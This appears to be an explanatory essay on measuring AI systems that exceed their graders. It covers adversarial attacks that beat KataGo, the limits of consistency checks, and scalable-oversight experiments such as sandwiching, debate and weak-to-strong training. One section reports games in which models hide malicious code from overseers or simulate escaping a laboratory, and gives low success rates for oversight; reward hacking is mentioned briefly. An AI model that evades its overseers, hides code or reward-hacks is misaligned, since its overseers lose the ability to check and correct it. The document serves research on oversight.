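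Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, even though its 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo under the Elo formula and make it by far the best Go player in the world. Giving each player a single rating can't capture these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur and the amateur beats the attacker.

An average can hide this weakness. If one opponent in a thousand knew the ring trick and always won with it, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. But opponents can learn the trick. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could use it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it also works against several other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

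Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring trick to its training. A new attacker using a variant of the trick still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to be superhuman.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against the final defender at a moderate level of search.
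- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it fell for the ring trick too.

More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to attack but does not fully protect it. According to *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the inputs. Hospital patients don't choose their scans to fool the software, so its average performance is a reasonable guide if the test scans resemble theirs. But fraudsters, hackers and opposing lawyers look for weak points. For a system that faces them, a high average score is poor evidence of reliability, even if it is far above any human's.

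Everyone could see that KataGo had lost, because the rules of Go determine a winner. A medical system might make an equally bad mistake without any visible sign. A directed search for contradictions may reveal such mistakes, but only if they conflict with another answer.

### Answers that are consistent and wrong

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* shows that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 30 items twelve times each. It gave the same label all twelve times for 25 items, but four of those labels were wrong. Without an answer key, nothing in the responses would distinguish these four from the 21 correct ones.

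Some useless forecasters also pass. As Paleka and colleagues point out, one that gives every event a 50% chance is consistent about opposites and reworded questions. It would fail a check that asked about three possible results of the same event, because its probabilities would add up to 150%. But adding more checks can't solve the problem completely. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster would pass any consistency test, however long.

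The same limit applies to a tumour that no radiologist can see. If a model reports cancer on a scan but not on a slightly brighter copy, doctors have good reason to distrust it. If it reports cancer on both, it may have found a tumour or mistaken the same harmless shadow for one both times. A model that calls every scan clear would also pass this consistency test, even though it would miss every tumour.

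If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen checks without a violation, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of similar checks, but we still don't know how often its answers are wrong. Passing is weaker evidence if developers train systems on the checks. This training may remove the contradictions that would have exposed a forecaster's mistakes without correcting the mistakes themselves, so nobody would notice them until the outcomes were known.

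## Testing the extrapolation with answers that are withheld and later revealed

Researchers can study mistakes that graders would miss by recreating the problem with less expert graders. They choose tasks that these graders can't judge reliably but somebody else can, and have them grade a system's answers. Then they reveal the correct answers and count the graders' errors. For example, family doctors might grade a model's readings of 1,000 old scans without seeing the biopsy results. If the doctors accept most of the wrong readings, radiologists have a reason to doubt their own grades of a model that reads scans better than they do.

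Several kinds of experiment use this idea.

| Design | Who works without the answers | Where the answers come from | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-experts with a model's help | Experts | How close non-experts get to expert judgement |
| Debate | A judge who hears two models argue | An answer key | How often the judge is right |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model that learns from a weak model's labels | An answer key | How far the strong model surpasses its teacher |
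| Easy-to-hard training | A model that learns only from easy questions | An answer key for hard questions | Whether the learning carries over |
| Backtest | A model that knows nothing after a certain date | Later events | How well the model forecasts |

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. It requires a model that is more able than one group of people but less able than a group of experts. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result.

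In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story question, too little to read the whole story. They could ask a chat assistant for help, but it often made mistakes.

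| | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, and closed more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. They were worse at judging whether their answers were right. On 84 MMLU questions, their combined votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Someone without the answer key would have expected about one wrong answer, when there were about 16.

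The task was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This let them learn which tactics worked, although their accuracy barely improved over time. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task who did much better than the others without help. The exclusions made it easier to describe the group as non-expert, but they also made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

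*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to open-ended work. A non-expert guides a model in writing software requirements, and an expert evaluation measures how well they match what the user wanted. This task is closer to real work, but the result is only as reliable as the expert evaluation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight methods assume one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. Experts may disagree on some parts, such as how much weight an experiment deserves, leaving researchers with no agreed answer to reveal.

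### Judges who hear both sides

In a debate experiment, two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. The debaters had the text and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that matched it. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single "consultant", a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

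| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of model judges, while making the consultant more persuasive lowered it. So a persuasive model is less of a problem if an equally persuasive one argues against it, at least when the truth is easier to defend, as it was here.

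The debaters' advantage in this experiment was access to a text, and a verified quotation can settle a question about a text. A superhuman system's advantage might instead be better reasoning, and quotations can't make up for a judge's weaker reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges could see everything, including the proposed answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. One model defended its own answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it.

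Adding the critic improved the judge's grading in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It had no detectable effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but evaluators can test for these two conditions before they rely on a critic.

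Rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference to the judges, but they may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates to train models on AI feedback. When the judge was weak, adding a reply to the critic raised the trained models' accuracy nearly to that of models trained with a better judge and no extra reply.

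People may gain less from debate when they start with a wrong belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference.

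The improvement is statistically significant, but even after the debate the judges may have done no better than guessing, which would give 50%. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, their score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

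### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Each of these experiments tests one gap or a few. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the gap by having many models play against one another in four games. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent trying to get past it. The researchers gave every model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then related both to its general ability.

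The pattern differed between games. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, the attackers' rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' rating hardly rose. More of the stronger attackers' code worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

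Engels and colleagues used these patterns to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The figure was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. The rates were lower for larger gaps. All these rates are for oversight with the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one.

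Taking smaller steps does not always help. Suppose overseers and opponents improve equally fast, and an overseer is evenly matched with an opponent of its own general ability. By the Elo formula, an overseer facing a system 400 points ahead succeeds about 9% of the time. With four steps of 100 points instead, each step succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed only 1.7% of the time.

If the rules instead give the overseer a 600-point advantage, the single jump succeeds 76% of the time and the four small steps together succeed about 80% of the time. A plan to supervise ever stronger systems one step at a time therefore needs evidence that the overseer has a large advantage at every step.

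A weaker grader's errors also depend on how closely it resembles the system it grades. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking answers helped less when the checker and the solver were more alike. They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the solver's overall accuracy.

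Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the solver and so accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only about 3 points. An experiment in which a small model grades a larger one from the same family may therefore be a poor guide to how people would grade either model.

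### Training on weak labels or easy questions

A system can learn from a teacher that knows less than it does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far it can surpass that teacher. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered is

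(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always surpassed their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the strongest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap when trained by the weakest teacher. Rewarding it for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it.

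Burns and colleagues think this works because the large student model can already do much of what the task requires, and the labels only have to show which task it is. But the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy those mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, tracing the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and to what the training rewards.

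These results are encouraging for training, but they don't solve the measurement problem. Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to tell that the students had surpassed their teachers.

Easy-to-hard studies use correct labels, but only for easy questions. A 2024 study by Hase and others found that training on easy questions often worked about as well on hard ones as training on hard questions did, according to Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Kordi and colleagues divided questions more finely by difficulty and got a less favourable result. They used the records of thousands of models to sort the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, then trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most at nearby levels and less at more distant ones. At distant levels, some models did worse than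 with no extra training.

They also found that, on most datasets, a question's difficulty for models had little or no relation to human measures of difficulty such as its school grade, its length or the number of steps in its solution. Earlier studies that used such measures may therefore have classed many questions as hard that are easy for models. The seven models tested had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much larger models may generalise better.

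### Models that know only the past

Backtests could measure forecasting far above human level, because past events provide the answers and no expert has to know more than the system. For example, a developer could train a model only on text from before 2016, then ask it in 2026 about events of the past ten years. Forethought suggests training highly capable models on old data for this purpose, because researchers could then test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. If people recorded forecasts on the same questions at the time, researchers could also check whether the model beats the best of them.

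The main danger is that later information leaks to the model. Suppose a model can forecast 70% of yes/no questions correctly, but its training text reveals the answers to 20% of them. It will score 76% (20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%). If the best human forecasters scored 74%, the model would appear superhuman even though it forecasts less accurately than they do.

Even after researchers remove every document with a later date, the remaining ones can reveal answers, since someone may have updated an old web page without changing its date. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Someone who knows about the pandemic of 2020 is more likely to ask whether schools would close that year than someone writing in 2015. Researchers can avoid this by using questions that people wrote at the time.

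Testers can also look for leaks by asking about events nobody could have foreseen, such as winning lottery numbers. A model that beats chance on these must have seen later information. Scoring no better than chance is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a major election result appears in far more documents than a lottery draw and is more likely to leak.

A clean backtest has other limits. A model trained only on old text has less training data than a current model, so its record may not apply to the current one. Forecasts about related events also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A hundred correct forecasts about banks in 2008 could all follow from one correct guess that there would be a financial crisis.

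### Predicting accuracy above a cut-off

Researchers can test upward extrapolation more directly by pretending that the known answers stop at some level of difficulty. They fit the relation between a system's score and its true accuracy below that cut-off, use it to predict accuracy above the cut-off, and then reveal the answers to check the prediction.

In a hypothetical example, non-experts grade a system's answers to tasks at eight levels of difficulty. The score is the share of answers they accept. The researchers know the true accuracy at every level but use only levels 1 to 5 to fit a straight line:

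true accuracy = 10.8 + 0.9 × score.

| Level | Score | Accuracy from the line | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 97.2% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 93.6% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 4 | 84% | 86.4% | 86% |
| 5 | 80% | 82.8% | 83% |
| 6 | 78% | 81.0% | 74% |
| 7 | 77% | 80.1% | 65% |
| 8 | 76% | 79.2% | 55% |

Up to level 5, the line is never off by more than half a point. Above the cut-off, it is too high by 7 points at level 6, 15 at level 7 and 24 at level 8, because the graders can no longer tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones. With 400 tasks at each level, chance could explain an error of about seven points, so it could account for the error at level 6 but not the errors at levels 7 and 8.

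An earlier cut-off would not have given the researchers a warning, because a line fitted to levels 1 to 3 predicts levels 4 and 5 to within one point. They could have passed that test, concluded that the graders were reliable, and been badly wrong about level 8.

A system can also do better than the line predicts if the graders start to reject correct answers they don't understand. Researchers have to use the revealed answers to measure both the size and the direction of the error. They should also write down their predictions before seeing those answers, or they may be tempted to choose a curve that happens to fit.

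Burden recommends describing an ability by the demands a system can meet, such as the largest maze it reliably solves, because an average score changes with the mix of easy and hard items. In a cut-off test, the difficulty scale should measure how hard answers are to grade. A long calculation that a computer can easily check should count as easy, even if it is hard to perform. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that school grade or question length would be a poor substitute for measuring grading difficulty directly.

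Kearns ran a similar test when he predicted the highest benchmark scores from lower ones. His predictions failed badly on two tasks, and he could not have identified those tasks from the lower scores.

### Whether a practice gap resembles the real one

Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment lack knowledge that other people have. The model may have read it in a textbook, and can tell them what to look up. Experts evaluating a superhuman system lack knowledge that nobody has written down. They may also make different mistakes: a beginner might accept a false claim because the terminology sounds right, while an expert might reject a true one because it contradicts an established theory. An experiment with beginners could therefore suggest that experts will overrate the system's answers when they would actually underrate them.

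Burns and colleagues raise two problems with their design. Their strong models learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level work of the kind the weak teacher was supposed to bring out. Superhuman ability may be harder to bring out, because the training text contains few examples of it. Future models may also imitate human mistakes easily, because they have read so many. In the experiments, larger student models were less likely than smaller ones to copy the weak teacher's errors, but this may not hold when the teachers are people.

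Combining different experts' knowledge could narrow the gap between the practice tests and the real problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from the judgments of experts who can say only that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

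Suppose each question has four possible answers and an expert correctly rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that is wrong 15% of the time will choose the ruled-out answer on 5% of questions, so the researchers can multiply that by three to get its error rate. This method could measure a system that knows more than any single expert. It would not work for diseases that no specialist can rule out, and the estimate would be biased if experts mostly ruled out answers that the system would never choose.

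Defenders of these designs accept that they are imperfect. Bowman and colleagues argue that the designs let researchers learn from experts where an oversight method goes wrong before its mistakes have real consequences. They aim for a method that works on the first attempt across many different tasks, which would be a reason to trust it where no expert can check. Burns and colleagues say their design removes one major difference between experiments and the real problem, and that researchers can keep removing others. Failures are also informative, because a method that can't handle a small gap with known answers is unlikely to handle a larger one without them.

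They also propose to go in small steps, with people supervising a slightly superhuman model, using it to supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this with a chain of models of increasing size. It substantially improved results on chess puzzles, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences among chatbot replies.

This reply is convincing for a small step in a field where the method has already passed several cut-off tests. Even then, the example of the hypothetical graders who were accurate up to level 5 gives a reason to expect larger errors than any seen so far. The reply is much weaker for a long chain of steps, because an error at one step can affect every later step and nobody has the answers needed to detect it.

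Researchers can sometimes raise the cut-off, however. When follow-up examinations reveal tumours that no radiologist saw, the patients' old scans become test items above the radiologists' level. Researchers can then measure how well the radiologists graded a model's readings of those scans, instead of estimating this from easier scans.
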